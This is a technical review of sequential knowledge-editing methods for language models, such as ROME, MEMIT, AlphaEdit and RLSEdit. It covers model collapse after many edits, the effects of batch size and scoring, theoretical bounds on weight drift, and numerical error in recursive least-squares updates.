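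Much of ROME's trouble with disabling edits came from its code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the original implementation handled keys inconsistently, and they use a corrected version called R-ROME. ROME's formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive if both k's are the same vector. If they are two slightly different versions of the key, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the weight change very large.

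Fixing this did not make ROME suitable for long streams of edits. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) used R-ROME to make 743 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time. The final success rate was 3.3 per cent.

In 2024, two other groups reported that editing damages models. Gu and colleagues, working at the same time as Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, studied only general abilities and found that editing harmed them. Yang and colleagues, in a paper that preceded *The Mirage of Model Editing*, reported that a few edits could make a model collapse.

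The biggest change since then is that editors now account for earlier edits. ROME and MEMIT do not, and they have done no better on newer models. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with zsRE facts one at a time. MEMIT's success rate was 99 per cent after one edit, 68 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after 100. ROME's fell to 8 per cent after 100.

That result looks much worse than MEMIT's 1,400 edits on GPT-J partly because of how the benchmarks are scored. A collapsed model still gets about half the maximum score on CounterFact but almost zero on zsRE.

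### AlphaEdit after thousands of edits

AlphaEdit, which is history-regularised, lasts longer. In the MEMOIR comparison its success was 98 per cent for one edit and still 84 per cent after 1,000. After 7,000 edits it was 2 per cent, and after 15,000 it was again 2 per cent, there being nothing left to lose. (The paper's own editor, which writes to a separate memory matrix and leaves the original weights alone, reached 87 per cent after 15,000.)

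Jung and colleagues ran AlphaEdit for 5,000 single zsRE edits and found that its performance dropped sharply after about 3,000. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, used AlphaEdit to make 8,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B and measured 16 per cent success on zsRE. This was below the 37 per cent that the unedited model scored on the same questions, because it had already learned some of the facts.

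The RLSEdit experiments gave very different results. After Wang, Lyu and colleagues made 10,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit still had 70 per cent success on zsRE with Llama-3-8B. On CounterFact, it scored 66.8 per cent with Llama-3-8B and 94.1 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source | Model | Dataset | Edits | Updates | AlphaEdit's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84 |
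| Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | 7,000 | 7,000 | 2 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | zsRE | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | zsRE | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Wang, Lyu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | zsRE | 10,000 | 100 | 70 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 8,000 | 8,000 | 73 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | CounterFact | 8,000 | 8,000 | 38 |
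| Wang, Lyu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 10,000 | 100 | 67 |
| Wang, Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 10,000 | 100 | 94 |

### Does batch size explain the gap?

On zsRE, editing success seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the number of facts edited. With the same editor and nearly the same model, success was 2 per cent in one experiment and 16 per cent in another after 7,000 to 8,000 updates. It was 70 per cent in a third experiment after 100 updates, even though that run contained more facts. The comparison isn't controlled, because one of the three experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 and each group ran its own setup.

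In theory, AlphaEdit's batch size shouldn't matter, because its sequential updates match the batch solution as long as the arithmetic is exact and the keys and targets stay fixed.

If batch size does matter, at least one of those conditions must have failed. Rounding error could be a cause, since it enters at each update. The search for targets could be another, because with single edits each search runs on weights that the previous edit has just changed, while in a batch of 100 all the searches can start from the same weights. The keys can also shift, because AlphaEdit edits five layers of Llama-3.

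MEMIT presents no such puzzle: it is history-agnostic, so splitting a batch changes the result even in exact arithmetic.

The CounterFact results don't fit the explanation so well. Llama-3-8B scored 73 per cent after 8,000 updates and 67 per cent after 100, the reverse of the expected order. Both runs left the model in poor condition. Locality was 48.5 per cent after 8,000 updates and 51.8 per cent after 100, about what random output would get, compared with 89.8 per cent before editing in the HiEdit tests. Generation entropy after 100 updates was 490, compared with 616 for the same model edited with RLSEdit. Evidently, 100 updates are enough to seriously damage a model if they contain 10,000 facts.

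Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the batch size while keeping the number of edits fixed. Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 200, 100, 50 and 10, which required 10, 20, 40 and 200 updates. MEMIT performed worse as the batches shrank. The decline was steepest at a batch size of 10, where all its scores fell noticeably.

*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* covers a much wider range of batch sizes, from 4,096 single edits to one batch of 4,096, again on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact but editing only one layer. Four sequential batches of 1,024 gave the best overall result for both MEMIT and EMMET. A single batch of 4,096 gave the lowest edit success, although larger batches preserved neighbouring facts better.

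The researchers conclude that smaller sequential batches scale better than one large one. However, they tuned λ, the weight on preserved knowledge, at a batch size of 1,024, so it's not surprising that 1,024 came out best. In their tuning runs, raising λ from 50,000 to 1,000,000 cut MEMIT's success from 97.7 to 33.2 per cent and increased locality from 73.2 to 87.6 per cent. A fixed λ also has to balance one new key in a batch of one but 4,096 in a batch of 4,096, so a fair comparison would tune it separately for each batch size.

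Large batches do seem to cause problems of their own. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes single batches of 500 to 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, where AlphaEdit and MEMIT generally performed worse as the batch grew. Each batch was applied in one update, so repeated updating can't explain the decline. The limit must also depend on the model and setup, because GPT-J handled a single batch of 10,000 facts well in the original MEMIT tests.

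*EAMET* (2025) starts from the idea that larger usable batches would allow fewer steps. It adds embedding alignment to AlphaEdit and tests the combination on 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, in batches of 100 to 500. The combination beat plain AlphaEdit at every batch size.

MEMIT probably works best with an intermediate batch size, because smaller batches mean more updates that don't account for each other, while very large ones require a single solution to fit too many facts. For AlphaEdit, the number of updates is a plausible but unproven explanation of the zsRE gap. A direct test would apply the same 10,000 facts to the same model with batch sizes of 1 and 100, but none of these comparisons includes one.

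### Some models and datasets are harder to edit

The model's effect is clearest in the RLSEdit experiments, which used the same editor, dataset and batch size for each model. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B had 94.1 per cent success, 75.3 per cent locality and an entropy of 624. Llama-3-8B had 66.8 per cent success, 51.8 per cent locality and an entropy of 490. The gap between the two models is larger than most papers report between competing editors.

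Wang, Lyu and colleagues suggest that Qwen tolerates direct weight changes better than Llama-3. On Qwen, their editor worked best with no penalty on weight changes, whereas on Llama-3 removing the penalty lowered success to 87 per cent. They also edited different layers in the two models (7 to 11 in Qwen and 4 to 8 in Llama-3), which could explain some of the difference.

Gemma-2-9B has the lowest CounterFact score in the table, but it may not be the most damaged model. Its score of 38 per cent lies between the 8 per cent it scored before editing and the roughly 50 per cent expected from noise. Its locality fell from 88.7 to 66.5 per cent, which is also partway to the noise level. The model could have learned some of the edits, or it could have learned hardly any and been drifting from its original answers towards noise.

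The point of collapse varies just as much between datasets. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on SelfCheckGPT, a set of machine-written biographies in which each edit replaces a false statement with a correct sentence. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when the model predicts the correct sentence perfectly and rises as the model gives that sentence a lower probability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perplexity was 6 after 100 edits and about 8,500 after 600, while locality fell from 93 to 5 per cent. When the same editor changed the same model one fact at a time, success was still 84 per cent after 1,000 zsRE edits.

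This is probably because a whole sentence is much more to write into a matrix than a name or a date. The effect varied between models. After the same 600 edits, Mistral-7B had a poor perplexity of 170 but kept 88 per cent of its locality.

CounterFact and zsRE are artificial, and real edits would look different. Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit from three question-answering datasets and edited only questions that the model had answered wrongly. Under realistic scoring, the editors they tested averaged about 10 per cent success after 1,000 sequential edits. *WikiBigEdit* (Thede and colleagues, 2025) uses real changes to Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's facts. Jung and colleagues cite this benchmark among the evidence that editing tends to tie a new fact to particular wording, so the model fails to use the fact elsewhere.

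### How scoring moves the breaking point

Many editing papers score answers by *teacher forcing*, where the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The test usually also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any errors the model would have made after that point.

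Yang, Sun and colleagues compared this with ordinary generation, in which the model generates its own answer, including where it ends, and another language model judges the result. For single edits on zsRE, average success across editors and models fell from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent. That average includes two editors that did extremely badly, but the corrected version of ROME and MEMIT fell only from nearly 100 to about 80 per cent on Llama-3-8B.

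A low score after thousands of edits is hard to interpret without the score after one edit. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited models with answers to medical exam questions that the models had previously got wrong. With a single edit per test, AlphaEdit corrected only 48 and 44 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on the two question sets. A similar score after thousands of edits would look like collapse but might only mean that the questions are hard.

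Strict scoring also changes the results for long streams of edits. In the HiEdit experiments, AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact after 8,000 edits fell from 73 to 12 per cent when the new answer had to be the model's top prediction instead of just more probable than the old one. Most of the apparent successes met only the looser test, which noise can be enough to pass.

Jung and colleagues applied the edits in the 3,000-case split of MQuAKE, a dataset that also tests reasoning from edited facts, one at a time. With teacher forcing, AlphaEdit scored 91 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 99 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the models had to generate the answers themselves, the scores fell to 60 per cent for Llama and 20 per cent for Qwen.

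This makes the 94 per cent for Qwen in the RLSEdit experiments less certain, because CounterFact success is also measured by comparing probabilities. The model's fluency and locality suggest that it was still working properly, but they don't show that it would have given the edited answers if asked directly.

Whether an edit appears to work also depends on the form of the prompt. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited zsRE facts using questions, then tested the successful edits with unfinished sentences, such as "Martha Neumark was born on". The model failed to give the edited answer about 70 per cent of the time, so they used CounterFact for the rest of the study.

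### What fails first

Collapse can mean that a model has forgotten its edits, has lost general abilities, or produces unusable output, and one can happen without the others. In the RLSEdit experiments, Qwen had lost the edits after 10,000 separate ROME updates but could still write. Its success on CounterFact was only 35.7 per cent, but its entropy was 620, about the same as for the models that were still working well.

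The earliest damage is usually to facts that nobody meant to change, so checking only whether the edits worked will miss it. Between 100 and 1,000 edits in the MEMOIR comparison, AlphaEdit's success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell only from 91 to 84 per cent, while its locality fell from 94 to 56. Jung and colleagues also found that locality on MQuAKE declined gradually while edit success held up. Under ROME, GPT-J's answers to neighbouring facts were already deteriorating when nearly all new edits still succeeded.

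General abilities often last longer than the edits, though this depends on the model. After the MQuAKE run, AlphaEdit had lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 74.8 to 71.6 per cent on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and from 80.2 to 77.2 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. By then the model could produce only 60 per cent of its edited answers unaided, though some of the edits that failed may never have worked in free generation. MEMIT, by contrast, had reduced the same model's scores on both tests to the level of guessing.

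In the 2024 study, GPT-J kept its task performance throughout MEMIT's gradual phase, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before the sudden collapse. Wang, Sun and colleagues made 20,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. With most of the editors they compared, general abilities and memory of the first 500 facts both dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Short-answer tests may also overstate how well general ability survives editing. During an AlphaEdit run, Wang, Lyu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B after every 2,000 edits to write a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The program was correct after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 and 6,000, it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". After 8,000, it compared each number with itself, so it would find a close pair in almost any list. After 10,000, the output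 was nearly blank.

These results come from a single programming problem, so the exact edit counts mean little. But the faulty programs at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 edits still looked like normal code, so a fluency score would probably not have detected the faults. MEMIT's answers to the same problem became garbled or empty much earlier in the run.

The order only applies while the decline is gradual. When GPT-J received a disabling edit, it simultaneously lost its earlier edits and its ability to do the four tasks, and the text it generated became unusable.

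## How far do the weights drift even in exact arithmetic?

Repeated editing can move the weights far from their original values even when every calculation is exact. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on this drift for each kind of editor. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for history-agnostic editors, grows logarithmically for history-regularised ones, and stays constant for batch-equivalent ones. In their experiments with 10,000 single edits, the editors fail in the order that the bounds suggest. The bounds' growth rates fit the data less well, and the batch-equivalent editor's weights are still moving at the end of the run.

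### Where the three rates come from

Each edit adds r gᵀ to the matrix, where r is the residual and g is the gain. The Frobenius norm of that change is the length of r times the length of g, so the total drift is at most the sum of these products. Liu and colleagues assume that every residual in the run has length at most C_r and every key has length at most C_k, so the rest of the proof is mostly about the gain.

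For a history-agnostic editor, the Gram matrix is always A₀ plus the outer product of the newest key. The Sherman–Morrison identity then gives

$$\|g\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{s}}{1+s}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of A₀ and s measures how unusual the key is. Nothing here depends on how many edits came before, so the ten-thousandth edit can move the weights as far as the first.

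A history-regularised editor adds every key to A, which makes later gains smaller. To bound these gains, the proof assumes that the keys cover every direction of the key space, so that every eigenvalue of their average outer product is at least some positive α. (Filtering engineers call this kind of condition persistent excitation.) After i edits, the smallest eigenvalue of A is then at least iα, so the gain is at most C_k/(iα). Summing this bound from i = 1 to t gives at most (C_k/α)(1 + ln t), because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + ln t.

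For a batch-equivalent editor there is no need to add up the steps, because the batch formula gives the total change directly as RKᵀA⁻¹. The norm of R is at most C_r√t, the largest singular value of K is at most C_k√t, and that of A⁻¹ is at most 1/(tα). The factors of t cancel, which leaves

$$\text{agnostic: }\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t\qquad \text{regularised: }\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\ln t)\qquad \text{batch-equivalent: }\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$$

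The theorem also covers editors that trim each update after computing it, for example by setting its small entries to zero. Such trimming never lengthens an update, so the same limit applies, but the theorem does not establish a slower growth rate.

### One weight, edited 10,000 times

Liu and colleagues use an example with a single weight to show that drift can grow this fast. In it, A₀ and every key equal 1, and every residual is the same number C.

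| Edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50C | 4.2C | 0.99C |
| 1,000 | 500C | 6.5C | 1.0C |
| 10,000 | 5,000C | 8.8C | 1.0C |

The history-agnostic editor adds C/2 with each edit. The history-regularised editor adds C/2, then C/3, then C/4, and so on. After t edits, the batch-equivalent weight is tC/(t+1) from its starting value.

"Residual" means different things in these columns. For the batch-equivalent editor, C is the error of the *original* weight, and the error remaining after t edits is C/(t+1). The other two editors apply a correction of size C at every step, however far the weight has already moved. If the history-agnostic editor had a fixed target and measured its residual on the *current* weight, the weight would move to C/2, 3C/4 and 7C/8, and never pass C. Under the same conditions, the history-regularised editor would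 become the batch-equivalent one.

In this example, the linear and logarithmic growth come entirely from residuals that don't shrink as the weight approaches its target (the β₂ = 0 case). A bound on the size of the residuals allows this case but isn't enough to determine whether it occurs.

Real facts also differ from each other, so their updates shouldn't all point the same way. If 10,000 updates of equal size were mutually perpendicular, their squared lengths would add, and the total drift would be 100 times the size of one update, compared with 10,000 times if they all pointed the same way.

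The model can lose its original knowledge even when the limit is constant. At 1.0C, the weight has moved all the way to the new target, and almost nothing of its original value is left.

### The 10,000-update experiment

Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 10,000 facts, one fact per update. They built history-agnostic, history-regularised and batch-equivalent versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, and ran them on CounterFact and zsRE. They counted an edit as a success only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. They also tracked the norm of the edited weights and scores on four tests of general ability, including SST and MMLU.

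Models edited with the history-agnostic versions lost their edits and their language ability within a few hundred edits, while their weight norms grew rapidly. The history-regularised versions lasted for thousands of edits, and the batch-equivalent versions still worked at the end. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, batch-equivalent AlphaEdit had 92.5 per cent success on Llama-3, 95.6 on GPT-J and 90.2 on GPT-2 XL.

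The researchers also tested intermediate editors by varying the parameters β₁ and β₂. On zsRE, raising β₁ from 0 to 0.5 made MEMIT's updates partly account for the keys from earlier edits, and the model stayed stable for longer. This is better evidence than the ranking alone, because only one part of the formula changed.

The drift of history-regularised MEMIT fits the logarithmic rate badly. Its weight norm surged at around 6,000 edits, and SST accuracy and edit success fell sharply at the same point. A limit on drift proportional to 1 + ln t rises by only 2 per cent between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. It also allows more than three-quarters of the 10,000-edit drift within the first 1,000 edits, so a model that was still stable after 5,000 edits should have been at little risk over the next 5,000.

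*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports results that match this timing. Its history-regularised MEMIT had 87.1 per cent success on Llama-3 after 5,000 single CounterFact edits and zero after 10,000. On zsRE, the same editor still had 93.2 per cent success after 10,000 edits, so the number of updates can't fully explain the failure on CounterFact.

Liu and colleagues correctly point out that the surge doesn't contradict their theorem, because C_r and C_k can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. But this means the theorem applies only while residuals and keys stay bounded. It doesn't predict when they will exceed those bounds or explain the feedback that makes them grow.

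The norm also oscillates strongly in the history-agnostic runs, especially in GPT-J, and can fall a long way from one edit to the next. The main plots don't show this because they include only every 400th step. A large fall means that one update cancelled much of what earlier updates had added. Because the gain is capped, such an update requires a very large residual, so these models were probably already well outside the range where a modest C_r would hold.

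### The batch-equivalent weights keep moving

For batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues give the norm of each edited layer after every 1,000 CounterFact edits. These are some of the figures, with test scores in per cent:

| Edits | Layer 4 norm | Layer 6 norm | Layer 8 norm | Success | MMLU | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 181 | 191 | 98.8 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 4,000 | 188 | 184 | 199 | 96.1 | 72.0 | 83.5 |
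| 7,000 | 202 | 187 | 207 | 94.2 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| 10,000 | 212 | 189 | 214 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

The norm of layer 4 rises by about a quarter (from 168 to 208 on zsRE) and is still rising at the end. Rounding error is an unlikely cause, since the edit scores are identical to those of a batch editor that solves for all 10,000 facts at once. The paper calls these norms "relatively stable", which is a fair description of layer 6 but overstates the stability of layer 4.

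A rising norm doesn't contradict the constant limit, because the size of C_rC_k/α is unknown. But the proof of that limit assumes that the edit keys cover all directions, which 10,000 keys can't do in Llama-3-8B or GPT-J. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so at least 4,336 directions remain uncovered. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384, which leaves at least 6,384. Keys in GPT-2 XL have only 6,400 entries, so 10,000 of them could span the space.

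Even if the keys span the space, the limit is useful only if α is reasonably large. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, collected about 40 million keys each from layer 8 of Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. The average singular value was close to zero, and the largest 1 per cent made up more than 23 per cent of the total. The keys are therefore concentrated in a small part of the space. In directions where they have almost no component, α must be tiny, which makes C_rC_k/α enormous.

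The preserved keys can partly substitute for the missing edit keys. With MEMIT's usual λ of 15,000, they keep A positive in every direction that Wikipedia text uses at all. The derivation then holds for the first 15,000 edits, but α becomes the smallest eigenvalue of the preserved keys' average outer product, and the constant is just as enormous.

### A square-root limit

The RLSEdit paper contains a more useful limit, with a very short proof. Wang, Lyu and colleagues compare the value of the objective at the edited weights with its value at W₀. Both penalties are zero at W₀, so only the squared original residuals remain. The optimum can't be worse than that, and none of its terms is negative, so the penalty on weight changes can't exceed the same sum:

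$$\|W_T-W_0\|_F\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|v_i-W_0k_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\;\le\;\frac{C_r\sqrt{T}}{\lambda}$$

Here T counts facts, however they are batched. The argument needs λ > 0 and preserved values that match the original model's outputs, which they do by construction. It holds from the first edit onwards, even if the keys don't span the space. For batch-equivalent MEMIT, the same argument works with the smallest eigenvalue of A₀ in place of λ².

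The square-root limit keeps growing, but for any realistic stream of edits it is far tighter than the constant limit. In Llama-3, the average squared length of a key is the sum of 14,336 eigenvalues, none below α, so C_k is at least √(14,336α). The constant limit is therefore at least C_r√(14,336/α), while the square-root limit is C_r√(t/(15,000α)). The square-root limit stays lower until t reaches at least 15,000 × 14,336, or about 215 million edits. The constant limit therefore explains very little of the batch-equivalent editor's stability over 10,000 edits.

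The drift in Qwen3 looks more like square-root growth than like a drift that has settled. If the drift is roughly perpendicular to W₀, its squared norm grows by the same amount as the layer's squared norm. For layer 4, that increase is about 6,400 between 1,000 and 4,000 edits, 5,500 over the next 3,000 and 4,100 over the last 3,000. Square-root growth would make the three increases equal. Logarithmic growth would make the last less than a third of the first, but it is nearly two-thirds. The slowdown is clearly gentle, although perpendicular drift is a rough assumption and this is one layer of one model.

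Wang, Lyu and colleagues' main theorem gives two further limits. In this notation they are

$$\|W_T-W_0\|_F\le\frac{1}{\lambda^2}\Big\|\sum_{i}(v_i-W_0k_i)k_i^{\top}\Big\|_F,\qquad \|(W_T-W_0)K_0\|_F\le\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{t}\|R_t\|_F$$

where R_t holds the residuals on the current weights just before update t. The limit on weights is useful when residuals point in many directions and cancel in the sum. In the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of edits. With the paper's setting of λ = 3 and the earlier example of one weight with keys of 1, it allows a drift of about 1,100C after 10,000 edits. The square-root version allows 33C, and the true figure is about 1.0C.

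The limit on anchor outputs is much stricter, because μ is 20,000 on Llama-3. If the original residuals have size C, the square-root version lets the outputs for the preserved keys shift by only 0.005C in total after 10,000 edits. RLSEdit can therefore let the weights move a long way as long as the anchor outputs barely change. On Qwen2.5-7B, where RLSEdit worked best with λ at zero, neither limit on weight drift applies. The amount of drift seems to matter less than which outputs it changes.

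They also prove that the weights converge if the averages of the key and key-value products do. With λ and μ fixed, the penalties matter less and less as edits accumulate, so the weights approach the matrix that best fits the edits, with no pull back towards W₀ or the anchors. As the researchers acknowledge, the result doesn't apply to streams that never settle into a stable pattern, which would include many streams of news.

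RLSEdit's retention of early edits suggests that some of the fixed-input assumptions fail in practice. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, overall success was 89.9 per cent, but 81.3 per cent for the first 4,000 facts and 71.2 per cent for the first 500. An exact least-squares solution gives every fact the same weight regardless of age. One likely reason is that RLSEdit changed five layers, so the Gram matrices of the higher ones may protect outdated keys for the oldest facts.

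### Leakage through AlphaEdit's projector

AlphaEdit is supposed to make drift harmless by keeping it in directions orthogonal to the preserved keys. Liu, Liu and Li measured the total change in the preserved outputs as the norm of (W_t − W₀)K₀, which they call *knowledge leakage*. During 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, leakage kept growing under AlphaEdit, with or without its history term, and it was often larger than under MEMIT.

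Leakage occurs because AlphaEdit allows updates along directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero. Liu, Liu and Li give a threshold of 0.02 for these eigenvalues. Sugawara and Okada (2026) study how to merge edits from several institutions in *FedAlphaEdit*, and bound an update's leakage by its size times the part of K₀ that remains after projection.

With a threshold of 0.02, squared leakage is at most 0.02 times squared drift, so leakage is at most about 14 per cent of the drift. The projector reduces the damage by a roughly fixed factor but does not stop the drift from growing, and if the drift grows without limit, so does this bound on the leakage.

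BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It puts the penalty on preserved outputs back into the formula, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the projector from the preserved keys and all the edited keys so far. The new projector keeps later edits out of directions that earlier edits have used heavily.

After 10,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BetaEdit's success rate was 73.2 per cent and AlphaEdit's was zero. On zsRE, the rates were 96.6 per cent and zero. The methods differed much less on GPT-J, where BetaEdit scored 86.0 per cent on CounterFact and AlphaEdit scored 82.6. GPT-J's MMLU score was about at chance even before editing, so it could show little damage.

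On Llama-3, removing either change brought CounterFact success to zero within 5,000 edits. One of the two reduced versions kept the penalty and the history term but never refreshed its projector. History-regularised MEMIT has the same two terms and no projector, and it still had 87.1 per cent success after 5,000 edits. A fixed projector may therefore do more harm than good in a long run, though the comparison isn't clean because MEMIT and BetaEdit weight the preserved keys differently. When the researchers added the refreshed projector to MEMIT, EMMET and a related editor called PMET, all three lasted for 10,000 edits.

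### When edits overlap

Liu, Liu and Li also prove that a history-regularised editor drifts less than a history-agnostic one. Their theorem compares total drift and gives no growth rate. It rests on the assumption that no two updates ever oppose each other, where the overlap between two updates is

$$\langle r_ig_i^{\top},\,r_jg_j^{\top}\rangle_F=(r_i^{\top}r_j)(g_i^{\top}g_j)\;\ge\;0$$

Two edits with similar keys and opposite residuals violate this, as in the earlier two-edit example. There the recursive editor drifted by 0.43 and the history-agnostic one by only 0.36, because its second edit undid part of its first. Keeping the history can therefore increase drift when edits conflict, because the editor protects the earlier fact. The strong oscillations in the history-agnostic runs suggest that real updates sometimes conflict too.

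The experiments still support the theorem's conclusion for ordinary benchmark streams. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3, the norm of the total change grew much less with the history term than without it. The researchers also tried to get the same benefit without history by doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, filling the history term with keys from random subjects, or zeroing the small entries of each update. All three reduced drift somewhat but made edits less successful. The random keys are the most informative control because they show that extra regularisation isn't enough unless it lies along the keys the editor has used.

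In *Hippocampal-like Sequential Editing for Continual Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present HSE, an editor that takes a different approach to convergence. HSE first weakens outdated facts by machine unlearning, then limits changes to parameters that strongly influence the output and replays earlier edits. They report that the weight norm grows much more slowly with these measures, and that models with larger original norms withstand more edits.

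According to Liu and colleagues, HSE's convergence proof assumes that all edit keys are perpendicular to one another. This assumption removes much of the problem. If A₀ treats all directions equally and the keys are perpendicular, the gain for a new key is the same whether or not A contains the earlier ones, so a history term would have no effect. Real keys overlap because they are concentrated in relatively few directions, and a 14,336-dimensional space can hold at most 14,336 perpendicular keys.

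HSE does better in practice than one would expect from its assumption, although not consistently. After 6,000 single edits to Llama-3, its success rate on zsRE was 97.8 per cent, level with batch-equivalent MEMIT, but on CounterFact it was 64.6 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for batch-equivalent MEMIT.

Liu, Liu and Li tested heavily overlapping keys by taking each key at the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", rather than at the end of the subject's name. After 300 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, success with the history term was 54.7 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for keys taken at the subject. After 2,000 edits, it was zero, compared with 95.6 per cent. A more exact solver would probably not have helped, because one matrix can't return very different values for nearly identical keys without large changes to its weights.

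## How much damage does rounding error do?

Rounding error loses some edits, but in float32, the standard number format for these calculations, it doesn't seem to make a model collapse by itself. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time, using three methods that would give identical results in exact arithmetic. Edit success was 81.2 per cent with the least numerically accurate method and 91.3 per cent with the most accurate. Formats with fewer digits, such as bfloat16, could do much more damage, depending on which numbers the editing method stores in them.

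### Why a recursive inverse is fragile

A computer rounds every result to the nearest number its format can hold. The float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, so one rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million. An error that small matters mostly when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, because the error may be large relative to their difference.

Each edit only adds kkᵀ to the Gram matrix A, so updating A involves no such subtractions. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse of A, the covariance matrix P, by subtraction. If a key points in a direction that earlier keys hardly used, P is very large in that direction before the edit and much smaller afterwards, so the formula subtracts one huge number from another.

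For a single weight with P = 94,906,280 and a key of 1, the exact value of the formula P − P²/(1+P) is just under 1. float32 numbers of this size are 8 apart, so 1 + P rounds back to P. P² rounds up slightly, and dividing it by P gives a result that rounds to P + 8, so the new P is −8. Starting from 100,000,000, the same steps give 0. Using the Gram matrix instead gives 1/P + 1, which float32 rounds to 1, and inverting that gives the right answer.

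If P is 0, the gain is also 0, and no later edit can change the weight. A negative P makes no sense as a measure of uncertainty. In the full matrix case, this corresponds to a negative eigenvalue, which means P is no longer *positive definite* (kᵀPk is no longer above zero for every nonzero k).

A negative eigenvalue in P can make an edit increase the error it is meant to correct. An edit multiplies the error on its own fact by 1/(1+s), where s = kᵀPk. Normally s is positive and the error shrinks, but a negative eigenvalue can make s negative. At s = −0.5, the gain has changed sign, so the edit pushes the output away from its target and doubles the error.

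Repeating the key makes the error grow before it shrinks. Suppose P is −0.25, so that the Gram value it implies is −4. Each repeat adds 1 to that value, so three repeats take it to −3, −2 and −1, while the error grows by factors of 4/3, 3/2 and 2, to four times its original size. On the fourth repeat, 1 + s is zero and the formula divides by zero. In practice, rounding would usually prevent an exact zero, so the weights would take one enormous step. After that, the Gram value becomes positive and the filter corrects errors normally again.

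P can also lose its symmetry. The entry in row 3, column 7 should equal the one in row 7, column 3, but the two may differ if the program multiplies the same numbers in a different order for each and so rounds them differently. Many programs compute Pk once and use it and its transpose to form the matrix they subtract from P. That matrix is symmetric apart from rounding, so subtracting it doesn't remove any asymmetry already in P.

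### What happens to an error once it is in

Suppose P has a small symmetric error and all later arithmetic is exact. The stored P is then the exact inverse of a slightly wrong Gram matrix, to which later edits add the correct terms. A filter with a forgetting factor φ multiplies the old Gram matrix, including its error, by φ at each step. With φ = 0.99, the error halves about every 69 steps. Without forgetting (φ = 1), the error stays in the Gram matrix, and its effect on P fades only in directions where later keys keep adding to A.

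*Error propagation properties of recursive least-squares adaptation algorithms* (Ljung and Ljung, 1985) showed that some recursive algorithms are stable against rounding error and others are exponentially unstable. According to *On the Numerical Stability and Accuracy of the Conventional Recursive Least Squares Algorithm* (Liavas and Regalia, 1999), Ljung and Ljung also proved the decay at rate φ for the ordinary recursion. *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with exponential forgetting factor* (Johnstone, Johnson and colleagues) proved a related result, that the estimate itself converges exponentially only if the filter discounts older data.

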